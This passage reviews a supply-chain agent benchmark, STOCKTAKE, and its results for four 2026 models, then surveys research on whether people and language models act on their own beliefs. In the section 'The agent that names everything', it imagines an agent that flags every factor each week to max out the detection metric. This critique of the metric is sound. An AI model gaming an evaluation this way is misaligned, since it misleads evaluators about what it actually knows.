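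The two figures are compatible. Suppose only the port is under stress, and one grader returns "port" while the other returns "port, freight". They disagree on the exact set but agree on "port", the only factor that counts here. However, the same calculation always counts the graders as agreeing when no factor is under stress, which is the case in about 48% of the weeks on the tapes. If the sample had the same proportion, the graders agreed in about 79% of the stressed weeks.

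Both checks used an earlier set of results from twenty seeds. Deb and Krishnan used the same settings to grade the other thirty seeds and the models they added later, but did not audit those labels. They also disclose that an earlier draft reported DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only twenty seeds because the grading software had been reading outdated files for the rest without raising an error. They have since regraded and rescored complete runs on all fifty seeds.

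### The four models

Deb and Krishnan ran four recent models once on each seed, for 200 episodes in total. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*), and DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 on July 8.

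Some of these companies already had stronger models. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering its Mythos model to a limited group, and that the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The results therefore describe only the models that were widely available in mid-2026.

The models differed little in how much trouble they noticed:

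| Model | Stress periods detected | Mean lag in weeks | Stressed weeks correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 250 of 283 (88%) | 0.42 | 515 of 677 (76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 248 of 283 (88%) | 0.40 | 502 of 677 (74%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 237 of 283 (84%) | 0.32 | 469 of 677 (69%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 246 of 283 (87%) | 0.32 | 544 of 677 (80%) |

The last column is lower than the first because one mention is enough to detect a whole stress period, while the weekly figure requires the agent to name a stressed factor again each week. The weekly figures also vary more across models, by 11 percentage points compared with 4 for detection of whole periods.

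Because these figures don't count false alarms, a model that reported problems with more factors each week would tend to detect more stress periods, and sooner. The short lags of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 are therefore weak evidence that they understood the situation better than the other two.

The costs varied far more. The table gives mean skill, with the median in brackets:

| Seeds | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
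|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated (11 seeds) | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.71) | −0.14 (−0.32) | −0.62 (−0.57) |
| Persistent (15) | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.70 (0.61) | −0.24 (−0.12) | −0.68 (−0.26) |
| Compound (23) | 0.86 (0.73) | 0.33 (0.35) | −0.06 (0.05) | 0.24 (0.32) |
| All (49) | 0.62 (0.65) | 0.49 (0.45) | −0.13 (−0.08) | −0.23 (0.15) |
| Seeds on which the model cost less than the floor | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

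GPT-5.4 did best but still missed more than a third of the possible saving. On average, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than if they had ignored the news and followed the base-stock rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average reflects some very expensive episodes. Its median is above zero, and it beat the floor on 28 seeds, seven more than Grok 4.5.

Three of the four models scored highest on the compound seeds, even though these seem the hardest. This may be because skill is measured relative to a floor set by a simple rule. That rule is nearly good enough when little goes wrong, and money spent on protection is easily wasted. It becomes expensive when several things go wrong together, so a sensible response saves more. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, and seven of the nine seeds on which it scored below the floor were compound.

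The knowing-doing rate was highest on the persistent seeds for every model:

| Model | Isolated | Persistent | Compound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

During long disruptions, the importer ran short in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the agent had correctly named a problem, partly because those weeks were so severe. Deb and Krishnan also observe that this rate falls as skill rises across models, although the pattern is loose. GPT-5.4 has the highest mean skill and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the lowest, yet both have an overall rate of 0.26. The rate therefore does not rank the models by how well they act, and Deb and Krishnan do not use it that way.

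### How firm the differences are

Each model ran only once per seed, so the scores include an unknown amount of random variation. Deb and Krishnan report setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for all four models. But Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports that setting (Willison, 2026, *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*), so its runs may have varied more than the reported setting suggests. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.85 in mean skill over 49 seeds, but it could easily change a score on a single seed.

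Differences in basic stock arithmetic are also an unlikely explanation, at least for the highest and lowest scorers. Saluru, Song and Kumaran (2026), in *Where Should the Code Go?*, gave models a series of late and corrected stock reports. The models had to work out the current stock, apply a given schedule of deliveries and sales, and report the final stock, the number of missed sales and when the first would occur. GPT-5.4 got all three answers right in 98.4% of the synthetic cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99.0%. The test did not measure how well the models forecast demand or choose orders.

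The same experiments are a reason to be cautious about comparing models through identical software, as Deb and Krishnan did. When Saluru and colleagues required the models to reply through a fixed answer form and raised the requested reasoning effort from low to high, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 82.3%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 98.4% to 94.8%. When the form was optional, high effort made little difference to either model. STOCKTAKE also collects orders and rationales through a form, so some of the difference in skill could come from how well each model uses the form.

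Deb and Krishnan conclude that, on this task, the failures of frontier models are "concentrated in control, not state estimation". The four models detected similar shares of the hidden disruptions, usually in the week they began, but their costs ranged from well below the floor's to well above it. Deb and Krishnan describe two ways that agents respond badly to a correct diagnosis. Some do too little and run out of stock, as when Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea through a port it knew was blocked. Others spend more on protection than the disruption would have cost them, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did during a two-week canal closure. Deb and Krishnan argue that they could reach this conclusion only because they used a fair oracle rather than a privileged one.

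## What a shortfall against a fair oracle shows

Deb and Krishnan built their oracle so that an agent's extra cost would show a failure to act on its beliefs, not a failure to form good ones. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The oracle has the same information as the agent.
2. The oracle reasons correctly from that information and chooses nearly the best action.
3. The agent's beliefs are about as good as the oracle's.
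4. Therefore, the agent's extra cost comes from its actions.

If the oracle has only the agent's information and uses it well, the agent could have avoided its shortfall. But the shortfall includes errors in belief as well as errors in action, so concluding that the agent chose its actions poorly requires independent evidence that its beliefs were good.

### The same dashboard, but different background knowledge

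The oracle and the agent receive the same weekly report, but only the oracle has the probabilities used to generate the hidden events. For example, the agent's instructions mention "sustained seasonal lifts" in demand, while the oracle's filter specifies that a lift raises average demand from 20 to 30 units, continues each week with probability 0.85, and lasts at most eight weeks.

Port congestion also continues each week with probability 0.85, up to a limit of eight weeks, so it lasts about five weeks on average, which the instructions do not mention. An agent that expects its first blockage to clear in a week or two has not reasoned badly from what it was given, but it will probably order less well than the oracle. It also has little chance to learn, because the average episode contains fewer than six stress periods across all six factors, or about one of each kind.

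Deb and Krishnan disclose this asymmetry and interpret a skill score of 1 as "Bayes-optimal given the true model", but part of the shortfall in lower scores still comes from information the agent lacks.

The agent sometimes knows more than the oracle, because it can pay for a briefing on the canal or an audit of the cheapest supplier, and the oracle never does. It can also know less. If it didn't buy from the cheapest supplier, the report doesn't show how much of an order that supplier shipped.

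### How close the oracle comes to the best policy

The oracle's filters are exact, but it only approximates the best choice. It considers only three order sizes, and it estimates the cost of each as if all later orders would ignore new evidence. That estimate leaves out the value of waiting a week to see whether a collapse in canal traffic was a false alarm, so the oracle may buy protection that a better planner would postpone.

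Agents spent less than the oracle's average in 33 of the 196 runs with a valid score, and the floor policy did so on one seed. Deb and Krishnan reply that the oracle is optimal on average but not on every tape. They are right that beating the oracle in a few runs proves little, since even well-judged insurance is wasted when nothing goes wrong. But the oracle's exact filters don't guarantee that its actions are optimal on average, and its short menu gives some reason to doubt that they are.

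The choice of seeds may also exaggerate the oracle's lead over the floor. Deb and Krishnan discarded candidate seeds on which the two cost nearly the same, since those would not distinguish good agents from bad ones. This favours histories in which this particular oracle did much better than the floor, so its lead is probably larger on the chosen seeds than on a random one.

Weak planning raises the oracle's loss, which makes agents look better than they should. The oracle's knowledge of the true probabilities has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect, so GPT-5.4's shortfall of 0.38 could be larger or smaller than the loss it could have avoided.

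### The agent that names everything

The evidence that the four models had good beliefs is that they named 84% to 88% of the stress periods, usually in the week the periods began. But an agent could write the same sentence every week: "Demand, the supplier, freight, the port, quality and the canal are all causing problems." The grader would assign all six labels, so the agent would detect all 283 stress periods with no lag and correctly diagnose all 677 stressed weeks, which is better than any model in the study.

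This agent's sentence contains no information about the world. It would produce 3,738 false alarms in the 623 calm weeks alone, and none would affect a published metric. If the agent ordered by the base-stock rule, its skill would be 0. Anyone who applied Deb and Krishnan's interpretation of the models' results to this agent would conclude that it understood everything and acted badly.

Deb and Krishnan argue that a written belief is a lower bound on what the model knows, so true detection can only be higher than the measured figure. That holds when a model notices a problem and doesn't mention it, but the metric overstates the knowledge of a model that names problems too freely.

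Researchers who detect anomalies in data streams have had a similar problem. Under the point adjustment scoring protocol, a detector gets credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any moment in it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, cites a 2022 finding that this protocol gave nearly perfect marks to random scores, and tests the metrics that replaced it. None of the replacements was easy to game with a single random attempt. When Lyu kept the best of many random attempts, several metrics rose steeply, but those based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, hardly changed on most datasets.

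There is no sign that the four models named everything. The rationales Deb and Krishnan quote mention particular readings. The imaginary agent shows only that high detection alone does not establish good beliefs.

Even a well-founded label leaves out much of what an order depends on. "Demand" covers both a seasonal rise to 30 units a week and a lasting decline to 14. An agent that wrote that demand was surging during a decline would get credit for a correct diagnosis while planning for twice its actual sales. "Port" covers both a customs hold that lasts about a week and congestion that lasts about five weeks. The two produce the same reading in the first week, so a good reasoner would consider both. The label cannot show whether the agent did.

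Comparing the models supports the argument better. Mean skill differed by up to 0.85, while detection differed by only four percentage points, so differences in detection are unlikely to explain the differences in cost. But two models that identify the same problems can differ in their estimates of how bad those problems are and how long they will last. The comparison also does not show what caused the shortfall that all four models share.

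### Two failures after a correct diagnosis

Deb and Krishnan present two runs in which they find no detection error. In the first, Claude Sonnet 5 played seed 1, where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24. The agent noticed trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order, hoping conditions would soon ease. In week 22, with no stock, it wrote that the berth wait was still 15 days but that 104 units, enough for four or five weeks, were due in weeks 23 to 25. It ordered nothing, and the delayed shipments landed together in week 25. The agent finished each week from 21 to 24 with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week.

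The agent correctly believed that the port was blocked, but wrongly believed that goods would start to arrive the following week. It may have relied on the estimated arrival weeks in the weekly report without allowing for the blockage. Given its belief about arrivals, ordering nothing by sea was sensible, because four or five weeks of stock would have lasted until the end of the episode. Asking the agent only whether the port was blocked would have shown a correct belief followed by a bad action, while asking "How many units will you have to sell next week?" would have revealed a belief error.

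A sea order in week 22 would not have helped. It would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, together with the 104 delayed units, which already exceeded the remaining two weeks of demand (about 60 units). Only air freight, or larger orders many weeks earlier, could have reduced the shortage.

The second run is DeepSeek-V4-Pro on seed 25, where the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 the agent wrote that the disruption was confirmed, citing the collapse in ship counts. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown in some units and ordered 80 more. With the 117 already in transit, that made 197 units for customers who wanted about 20 a week. In week 6 it correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. It finished with a cost of $7,950 and a skill score of −1.45.

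This was far too much protection for a two-week closure. But the agent could not have confirmed a closure from the ship counts in week 4. After a week in the "watch" condition, the counts justify only a 0.71 probability of a closure, because a false alarm could also explain them. The agent was therefore overconfident, even though the benchmark recorded a prompt and correct detection.

The agent also could not yet know whether the closure would be short or long. If it expected the closure to last many weeks, a large order shipped around the Cape was a reasonable response to a poor forecast, but if it expected two weeks, the order was an action error. STOCKTAKE does not require agents to state how long they expect a disruption to last, so its records are not enough to tell which error the agent made.

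Okcu and colleagues describe a much clearer kind of action error. In three examples from their grid world, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then moved that way anyway. The stated belief was about the action's immediate result, so we don't need an unrecorded forecast to connect the belief to the action.

Deb and Krishnan also give counts to show that the two runs are typical. In 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, GPT-5.4 named quality problems but never ordered an inspection. Not inspecting may have been good judgement. When quality is at its worst, a batch of 20 units contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves a $15 charge and at most a $20 missed sale, so a $40 inspection saves at most about $29. An inspection can pay for itself only on batches of 28 units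 or more.

In 87% of the seeds with a freight spike, GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight rate. But fixing the rate during a spike locks in a price about four times normal. Agents should fix it earlier, while rates are still tightening, and STOCKTAKE does not grade whether they recognise that stage.

On each of the nine seeds where Claude Sonnet 5 scored below the floor, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it fell short. It might still have scored below the floor without air freight, since the units it flew in may have prevented missed sales. The events on each tape are fixed, so an evaluator could test this by replaying the same sea orders without the air orders.

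### Why the knowing-doing rate is not a fault rate

It is tempting to treat each week that raises the knowing-doing rate, a shortage despite a correct diagnosis, as a failure to act on knowledge. Deb and Krishnan warn against this and publish the shortage rate for the weeks that agents failed to diagnose:

| Model | Diagnosed stress weeks | Undiagnosed stress weeks | All stress weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
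| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

(The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of weeks in each.) Every model ran short more often when it had diagnosed the problem. Diagnosis probably didn't cause the shortages, since severe disruptions are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves.

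In medicine, this problem is called confounding by indication. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated a treatment that multiplied a patient's odds of death by 0.6. When the sickest patients were much more likely to receive the treatment, it appeared to multiply the odds by 1.6 in a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients. Adjusting for an accurate measure of severity generally recovered the true effect. With a poor measure, larger studies were more likely to report a nonexistent harm, so adding seeds to STOCKTAKE would not solve the problem by itself.

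The last column of the table also shows the knowing-doing rate each model would have if it placed the same orders but named all six factors every week. All its stressed weeks would then count as diagnosed, and its rate would fall. Claude Sonnet 5's would drop from 0.34 to 0.30 with no change in its knowledge or orders.

The rate also assigns shortages to the wrong weeks. For example, week 22 of Claude Sonnet 5's run on seed 1 counts as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, although the model was out of stock because of much earlier decisions.

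Excessive caution does not raise the rate. An agent that ordered 100 units every week would seldom run short, so its rate would be near zero. But with normal demand and deliveries, it would pay about $30,000 in holding charges over the episode, more than three times the floor's total cost on seed 1. Deb and Krishnan think the two models below the floor failed by overspending, but acknowledge that they base this on reading individual runs and have not broken down those two models' costs.

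### Single runs and unstable ratios

Each model played each seed only once, but Deb and Krishnan argue that a gap of 0.85 in mean skill is far too large to be noise.

Scores on other benchmarks vary considerably between repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 problems. The share solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In business simulations, small early differences can grow. Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each on one seed of Business Arena, and 35.2% of the variation in final net worth came from differences between runs of the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $40,804 with a standard deviation of $46,130. Pan and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between models account for about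 63% of the variance in single-run scores, and about 89% if each score is the mean of five runs.

STOCKTAKE averages over 49 seeds, which cancels some of this noise. Suppose a model's skill on one seed has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two models' means would then have a standard error of about 0.2. The main contrast, a gap of 0.85, would be more than four times that, so noise would be unlikely to explain it. But the gaps of 0.13 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.10 between Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be well within the noise. On the 11 isolated seeds, the standard error would be about 0.43, so Claude Sonnet 5's lead of 0.54 to 0.21 over GPT-5.4 would also be uncertain.

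STOCKTAKE divides by the gap between floor and oracle on each seed before averaging, so the mean can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the gap is $500 on one seed and $2,500 on another, and an agent spends $500 more than the floor on the first and $1,500 less on the second. Its scores are −1 and 0.6, and their mean is −0.2, which suggests that it did worse than the floor. But it saved $1,000 in total out of a possible $3,000, a score of 0.33.

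Forecasters usually avoid this by averaging first and dividing afterwards, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) does. With this method, STOCKTAKE could also include the seed it now leaves out because the floor beat the oracle. The choice of method could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a mean skill of −0.23 but a median of 0.15.

Pohle and colleagues also treat skill scores as estimates that need a margin of error, which they calculate by resampling. For STOCKTAKE, this would mean drawing 50 seeds at random with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this many times. Four models and three groups of seeds give 12 scores to compare, so the margins must be wider than for a single score to be reliable for all 12 together.

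Another option is the interquartile mean, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends for scores that a few tasks can dominate. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes rankings steadier, but it could drop the rare, ruinous episodes that a business would most want to know about.

### Changes that would separate the errors

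The most useful change would be to ask for probabilities. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) does this with three small open models playing five games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker. After each move, the model responds to a separate request for its probabilities over the opponent's hidden state, and a program compares them with a posterior that assumes the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. The program scores trivial agents the same way. The models came closer to the posterior than an agent that always gives equal probabilities, but on average they were further from it than an agent that never updates its starting belief, a result that a detection rate would not have revealed.

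Kingston and colleagues also withhold a score if a model states the same belief and takes the same action in situations where the posterior differs. The agent that names everything would fail that check if it also placed the same order every week. It would pass if it varied its orders, but comparing its stated beliefs with the posterior would still show that they don't match.

STOCKTAKE's filters already calculate a posterior for each factor every week, so its order form would only need fields for the agent's own probabilities. The form should also include fields for how long the agent expects each disruption to last and how many units it expects to arrive next week, since the two failures above depended on those beliefs. The benchmark could also count false alarms in the free-text rationales.

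The evaluator could then build a belief-conditioned reference by giving the agent's probabilities to the oracle's planner. This reference and the fair oracle would use the same short menu and simplified forecasts, so comparing them to measure belief error would partly cancel out the planner's weaknesses. Conversely, the evaluator could give the agent the filters' probabilities each week, as Chattopadhayay and Halder do in their own tasks. If Claude Sonnet 5 still ran short at a blocked port, a wrong belief about the port's condition could not be the reason, though a wrong belief about its deliveries could.

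The evaluator could measure what the oracle gains from the true probabilities by giving the agent the same tables, or by building a second oracle without them. Pan and colleagues built strategies for Business Arena that use only what an agent can see, including some that keep explicit beliefs and revise them as results come in. In one of their tests, demand estimated from public evidence alone had a correlation of 0.972 with the hidden values. A similar test would show how much of STOCKTAKE's hidden world a careful reader could work out from the instructions, though people who know a simulator may still write better rules for it than a newcomer could.

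The oracle needs more order sizes and the option to buy briefings. Deb and Krishnan suggest repeating each run and adding a clairvoyant reference, which would put an upper limit on the gap between the oracle and the best fair policy. An evaluator could replace the knowing-doing rate with the expected cost that each weekly order adds, measured by letting the oracle take over after that order. This would attribute a shortage to the week that caused it and count money wasted on protection as well as missed sales.

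## Do agents choose the best response to their own beliefs?

A best response to a stated belief is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is correct. In many games, the hidden state is another player's next move. If b(y) is the probability a player gives to the opponent's move y, and u(x, y) is the player's payoff from playing x against y, the best response is the action x that maximizes Σ b(y)u(x, y), summed over the opponent's moves.

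Suppose a safe action always yields 5, while a risky one yields 8 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if not. A player who states a 0.4 probability of cooperation expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 from the risky action, so the safe action is the best response to that belief. Choosing the risky action is therefore a mistake by this test, even if the opponent cooperates and the player receives 8.

Researchers usually report the share of choices that are best responses to the stated beliefs. Calculating this share doesn't require a posterior, because it doesn't matter whether the stated probability was right. But every failure counts the same, however large the loss. A player who states a probability of 0.49 and takes the risk gives up 0.06 in expected payoff by their own estimate, while one who states 0.1 and takes the same risk gives up 2.4.

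### People in laboratory games

Economists developed this measure to check a basic assumption of game theory, that people form expectations about others and act on them. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had pairs of people play the same two-action game 60 times. Before each choice, players reported how likely each of the opponent's moves was, and they were paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. About 75% of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. These beliefs often differed greatly from a simple count of the opponent's past moves, but they explained the players' choices better than the count did.

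*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, a 2008 paper by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, reported much less consistency. Participants played 14 games with three actions each and got no feedback between games, so they had to predict the opponent from the payoffs alone. In almost half of the games, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when choosing an action. In 2009, Pedro Rey-Biel reported that participants in ten simpler three-action games chose the best response to their beliefs 67% of the time.

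| Experiment | Actions available | Best responses | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | About 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | Just over 50% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% |

When the rates are rescaled so that random choice scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1, Nyarko and Schotter's players and Rey-Biel's both score about 0.5, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's score a little over 0.25. People therefore often fail to act on beliefs they can state, even in small games where they can see the payoffs.

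Some of these failures may not be mistakes. A cautious player may prefer a guaranteed 5 to a gamble worth 5.5 on average, and a generous one may care about what the opponent earns. Rey-Biel discusses both possibilities.

### Early experiments with language models

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs that used simple strategies. A win earned 2 points and a tie earned 1, so random play would average 1 point a round.

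Against a program that always made the same move, GPT-4 consistently chose the right reply after about three rounds, while GPT-3 did little better than chance. GPT-4 also improved against programs that cycled through two or three moves. But no model did much better than chance against a program that made its favourite move 70% of the time and each of the other two 15%. Always playing the move that beats the favourite would have earned 0.7 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.55 points a round.

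Fan and colleagues interpreted these results as failures to form beliefs. They assumed that a model that knows the opponent's next move will always choose the right reply. Their own results from another game cast doubt on this. In that game, one of the opponent's two actions gives the opponent a higher payoff whatever the player does, so the player can work out what the opponent will do and choose the better reply. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for its action, it chose correctly at most 10% of the time. When they first asked it to predict the opponent's action, it predicted correctly at least 95% of the time but chose the right action only 60% to 75% of the time. When they told it the opponent's action, it always chose correctly.

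In the study, the models made two kinds of error after correctly predicting the opponent's action. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to use its prediction, whereas GPT-4 more often revised its prediction while choosing its own action. GPT-4's action may therefore have been the best response to its revised belief, even though it was inconsistent with its stated belief.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the assumption about rock-paper-scissors directly. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what a partner will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that partner. In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. The model also predicts the partner's moves in response to a separate prompt, and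 a program calculates the regret the model would have had by always playing the best reply to its prediction. Subtracting this belief-conditioned reference from the model's actual regret gives the action error.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret from acting on predictions | Actual regret | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 | 0.923 |
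| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 | −0.470 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played little better than random. In a further test, Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the partner's actual next move. Its regret was still 0.238, nearly three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habit from experience.

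The distilled DeepSeek model in the last row shows the opposite pattern. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and it played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. Its action error is negative because it did far better than it would have by following its own predictions. It was less reliable with partners that responded to its moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, its regret was 4.789 per round, whereas acting on its predictions would have given 0.945.

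In April 2025, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues published a widely quoted measurement of the knowing-doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used a multi-armed bandit task, in which the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, called arms, to learn which gives the highest average reward. A standard algorithm for this task is upper confidence bound (UCB). It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms tried less often, then picks the arm with the highest score. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them.

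The model identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of its rationales, but it chose that arm after only 21% of these correct rationales. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. This is a gap between an answer and an action, because the model had already identified which arm to press and did not have to convert a belief about rewards into a choice.

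The agent's main weakness was that it tended not to try new arms. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every arm once at the start, the 27B model nearly matched UCB. They also trained smaller Gemma models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. This training lowered regret and made the models explore more, though still not optimally. By 2026, the best models explored well enough to complete every episode of Park and colleagues' grid task.

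### Beliefs decoded from inside a model

A model that predicts well when asked may not use the same estimate when it plays. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) therefore measured beliefs in two ways. They measured verbal beliefs by adding a question to the record of the game. They measured internal beliefs with a probe, a simple linear model that predicts a hidden fact from the numbers inside the language model just before it chooses an action. They trained each probe on games where they knew the answer and tested it on other games.

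They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose internal workings are open to researchers, in three games:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose between two actions. The opponent plays each action with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds.
- In a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one hidden card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
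- In The Chameleon, players take turns to give a one-word clue about a secret word. One player, the chameleon, does not know the word and tries to avoid detection.

Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues used a cruder method because they could not train an ordinary probe. Grading only what a model writes may therefore underestimate how much information it has.

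Both kinds of belief became less reliable as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would require. For internal beliefs, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other games. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

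Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's beliefs with its actions in 1,000 matrix games. For each game, they calculated the expected payoff of the model's own play, of the best response to its decoded belief, and of the best response to the opponent's true strategy. In about 95% of games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. Verbal beliefs showed the same pattern.

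The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts even small departures from the best response. A best response puts all its probability on one action, while the model splits its probability between two. If the model gives 0.98 to the better action, switching to the best response would earn only slightly more, but the game still counts towards the 95%. Sobotka and colleagues report that their main conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely action.

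The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play got only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal play. In a two-action game, this is equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time, weighting games by their stakes. Acting on the decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of Llama's shortfall from optimal play. The remaining 3.8% comes from inaccurate beliefs and missing information combined.

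Some of Llama's action error came from a preference for the label A, which had nothing to do with the opponent. The model often gave the best response to its own belief a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when the action was labelled B. The preference for A remained after Sobotka and colleagues swapped the order of the labels, even though A was no longer the first option.

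They then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, in effect giving the model information it already had. This changed the models' choices substantially and reduced their preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs in any of the three games. In Fan and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 made no mistakes when told the opponent's action. One possible reason is that with a single certain move, it only had to compare two payoffs, whereas a probability requires the model to calculate an average payoff for each action.

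In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues changed the belief directly by shifting the model's activations in the direction the probe associates with a different belief. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when that belief is true. The choices did so in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, compared with 50% expected by chance, but only at close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon. The decoded belief therefore has some influence on the action, but the model may rely mostly on other information.

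Newer models showed a smaller gap. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. For GPT-5.4 mini without a scratchpad, choosing the best response to its own verbal belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games. This share rose to 28.1% when Sobotka and colleagues added a third action.

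### Guessing while two cups remain

Matrix games require the model to compare expected payoffs, but the cups task of Sin and colleagues needs almost no arithmetic. When only cups 2 and 4 could still hide the red cylinder, an agent that answers will be right half the time. If it lifts one more cup first, it will know the answer and lose only a little reward for the extra step. An agent that writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then answers "cup 4" has therefore made the wrong choice despite a correct belief.

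Sin and colleagues tested three small Qwen models that can read images on three benchmarks: games like the cups task, exploring a large picture through a small window, and searching simulated kitchens. The agents had instructions to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. When the evidence was still insufficient and the agent's own belief line listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of those turns, depending on the model and benchmark.

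Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess at cup 4 gets the same reward as an answer backed by evidence. Sin and colleagues instead reward each turn using the exact posterior. Observations in these tasks contain no noise, so the simulator can compute the posterior just by ruling out the possibilities that contradict them.

A reference policy then estimates the value of each possible action from the posterior by looking ahead. With cups 2 and 4 remaining, lifting either one gives the agent a reward of 0, and answering "cup 4" gives −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is under that cup. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, does not use the agent's belief line to calculate this reward. But each update makes an entire well-rewarded turn more likely, including the belief line.

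After training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns with insufficient evidence and several answers still on their list. Their accuracy was on average 17.1 percentage points higher than that of the original models without a belief line. Asking the original models to write a belief line raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

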